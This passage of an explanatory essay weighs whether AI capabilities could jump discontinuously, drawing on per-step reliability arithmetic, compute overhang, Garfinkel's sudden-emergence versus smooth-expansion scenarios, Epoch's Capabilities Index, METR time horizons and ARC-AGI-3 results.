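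For AI, the most obvious equivalent of *k* is how much further improvement follows when AI systems help with AI research. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that such feedback would cause a discontinuity only if the ability to help with research appeared suddenly. Otherwise, AI that speeds up research slightly should come before AI that speeds it up enormously, so the acceleration would be visible early.

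Long tasks can have a similar effect without any feedback. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ, as with copying a technique of many steps. It therefore succeeds half the time on tasks of *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps.

| Success rate per step | Steps it can complete half the time | Chance of completing 500 steps |
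|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.7% |
| 0.995 | 138 | 8% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 61% |

Someone who needs 500 correct steps would see an almost useless system become a fairly good one, even though its reliability at each step rose by less than one percentage point.

How abruptly a system becomes able to complete long tasks depends on how fast its error rate falls. If the error rate halved every four months, the chance of completing a given long task would take about a year and a half to rise from 10% to 90%. A design change could produce a faster rise. If a new method let a system with a success rate of 0.99 on each step catch and repair nine in ten of its mistakes, that rate would rise to 0.999. The system could then handle tasks ten times as long, a gain that would otherwise take about 13 months. The gain might be smaller in practice because mistakes are not independent. A system that has misunderstood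 its task may repeat the same error at every step without detecting it.

The supplement suggests that a lack of long-term memory and continuous learning might be holding AI back, and that progress could leap once developers supplied them. It also says that nobody knows where the thresholds are. Brain size alone is not a promising candidate for the cause of such a leap. The human brain grew to three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, while language models grew from 1.5 billion weights in GPT-2 to an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. Model size therefore tripled more than six times, and abilities improved greatly, but no single tripling reproduced the human leap.

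### Unused computing power

A new idea could have a sudden effect if the resources needed to exploit it already existed. Forecasters call such unused resources an overhang. If Byrnes is right that one video-game processor is enough to run such a system, the world's data centres could run huge numbers of them as soon as someone found the algorithm. Even if his estimate is wrong, training a model usually takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has just finished training could run many copies.

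AI Impacts answers that almost all software can be copied this way. A company that writes a better music player can copy it millions of times, but each copy replaces a slightly worse player, so the world changes little. Copying an AI would cause a leap only if the AI were already much better than the programs it replaced. An overhang can therefore make a leap larger but cannot start one.

A sudden increase in spending could produce a jump in AI progress, though perhaps not a large one. One participant in the discussion of *a prior for technological discontinuities* considered a hypothetical secret project costing $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the $100 million projects of the time. The participant estimated that it would have been slightly under four years ahead, because the computing power used for AI was growing so fast. The same participant thought GPT-3 was a poor example of a technological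 leap, since OpenAI had built it by spending more to extend a known trend.

### Sudden emergence and smooth expansion

Arguments about feedback and spare computing power often concern what happens after AI matches people, which is a separate question from whether AI reaches that point suddenly. Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) calls a sudden arrival "sudden emergence" and rapid improvement afterwards an "explosive aftermath". *Sudden emergence*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, notes that people who speak of a "hard takeoff" often don't make clear which of the two they mean.

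Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that classic arguments about AI risk usually assumed sudden emergence without defending it. In an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he described a "brain in a box" scenario, in which there are only narrow systems with modest effects for years, and then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a program with roughly the abilities of a person.

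He contrasted this with smooth expansion, in which AI systems take on more tasks each year and individual systems gradually become more general, work for longer and need less supervision. In this scenario, by the time one system can do everything a person can, it is already far better than people at most of those tasks, and many other powerful systems exist.

Generality might also increase very little. Garfinkel described his colleague Eric Drexler's view that specialised systems often perform better and are easier to build than general ones, much as workers in a large economy specialise. This view looked more plausible in 2020, when a separate network for each Atari game usually worked better than one network for all of them. Since then, developers have built single language models with many skills.

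Garfinkel's scenario of smooth expansion has matched events better, since language models became useful for many tasks long before any system could do everything a person can. If smooth expansion continues, developers will see minor safety failures before catastrophic ones, and governments will have time to prepare, though Garfinkel pointed out that they may not use that time, as climate change shows. But smooth expansion so far doesn't rule out Byrnes's scenario, in which the leap comes from outside the existing trend.

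### Reasoning models on a capability index

Reasoning models, which are language models with an added stage of reinforcement learning, are the best recent candidate for a small design change with an abrupt effect. OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The highest score on the index rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 135.9 in September. Converting that 5.9-point rise into years of progress requires choosing an earlier rate to measure it against.

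| Baseline | Earlier rate | Time needed for 5.9 points | Time ahead, after subtracting the three months that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 (125.8 in March 2023) to the June 2024 record | 3.4 points a year | 21 months | A year and a half |
| Epoch's longer trend before April 2024 | About 8 points a year | 9 months | Half a year |

The second rate comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which reports growth of about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before.

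By December 2024, when the full version of o1 was available, the record was 142.3. Measured against the same two baselines, that six-month gain put the record between one and three years ahead. But much of the gain made up for slow progress after GPT-4. If the record had risen from GPT-4's score at the longer trend's rate, it would have reached about 140 by then, so o1 was only about four months ahead of that line. GPT-4 may have been unusually good for its time, which would make o1's lead larger. Even the highest of these estimates is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires.

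The lasting change was in the rate of progress. A September 2026 analysis by Epoch estimated growth since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The record rose from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. This resembles the pattern Grace found, in which a leap often marks the start of faster progress, although here the leap was small. Reasoning models may not explain all of the acceleration, since Epoch dates it to several months before o1 and developers were also spending more on computing power.

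### Longer tasks

METR, which tests AI systems, uses a measure closer to the calculation about steps. This measure, a model's 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period from 2019, but every 89 days from 2024. Later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic put the recent doubling time at about four months.

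These numbers have become less reliable as models have improved. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May, it reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The measure therefore can't show whether later models followed the trend or jumped above it. METR's tasks are also mostly software work, so a longer horizon is only weak evidence of broader ability.

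The fast trend also makes a leap of a given number of years much larger. If horizons double every four months, a one-year leap multiplies the horizon by eight, from two-hour tasks to 16-hour ones, for example. A ten-year leap would multiply it by about a billion. AI could therefore cause serious shocks without a jump that AI Impacts would count as a discontinuity.

### A benchmark that went from near zero to near perfect

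Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more abruptly than the Capabilities Index. This benchmark, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, places AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments where they must work out what to do without instructions. People can solve all the environments. ARC Prize has published the following results.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
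| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with ARC Prize's standard software | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with software features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The last two rows are for the same model on the same day, but with different harnesses, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize treats 62.7%, from its standard harness, as the figure to compare with other models. The second harness also used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the information it has available while it works. Better models therefore raised the score by about 62 percentage points between March and September, and the different software added another 37.

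Astra made a large gain on ARC-AGI-3 but stayed close to the existing trend on the Capabilities Index, so the gain was not a similar leap in general ability. Scores on a single benchmark can rise quickly once models acquire the few skills it requires, while an index of many benchmarks averages out such changes. The gain on ARC-AGI-3 also cannot be expressed in years of progress, because the benchmark had existed for only six months.

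The harness still raised the score by 37 points without changing the model's weights. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their supplement that an improvement in memory might suddenly make AI more capable, and better handling of context is a similar improvement. Researchers could test whether its effect is that broad by giving the same features to several older models and running them on unrelated long tasks. If those models improved as much as Astra did on ARC-AGI-3, developers would have found a small change that lets existing systems do far more.
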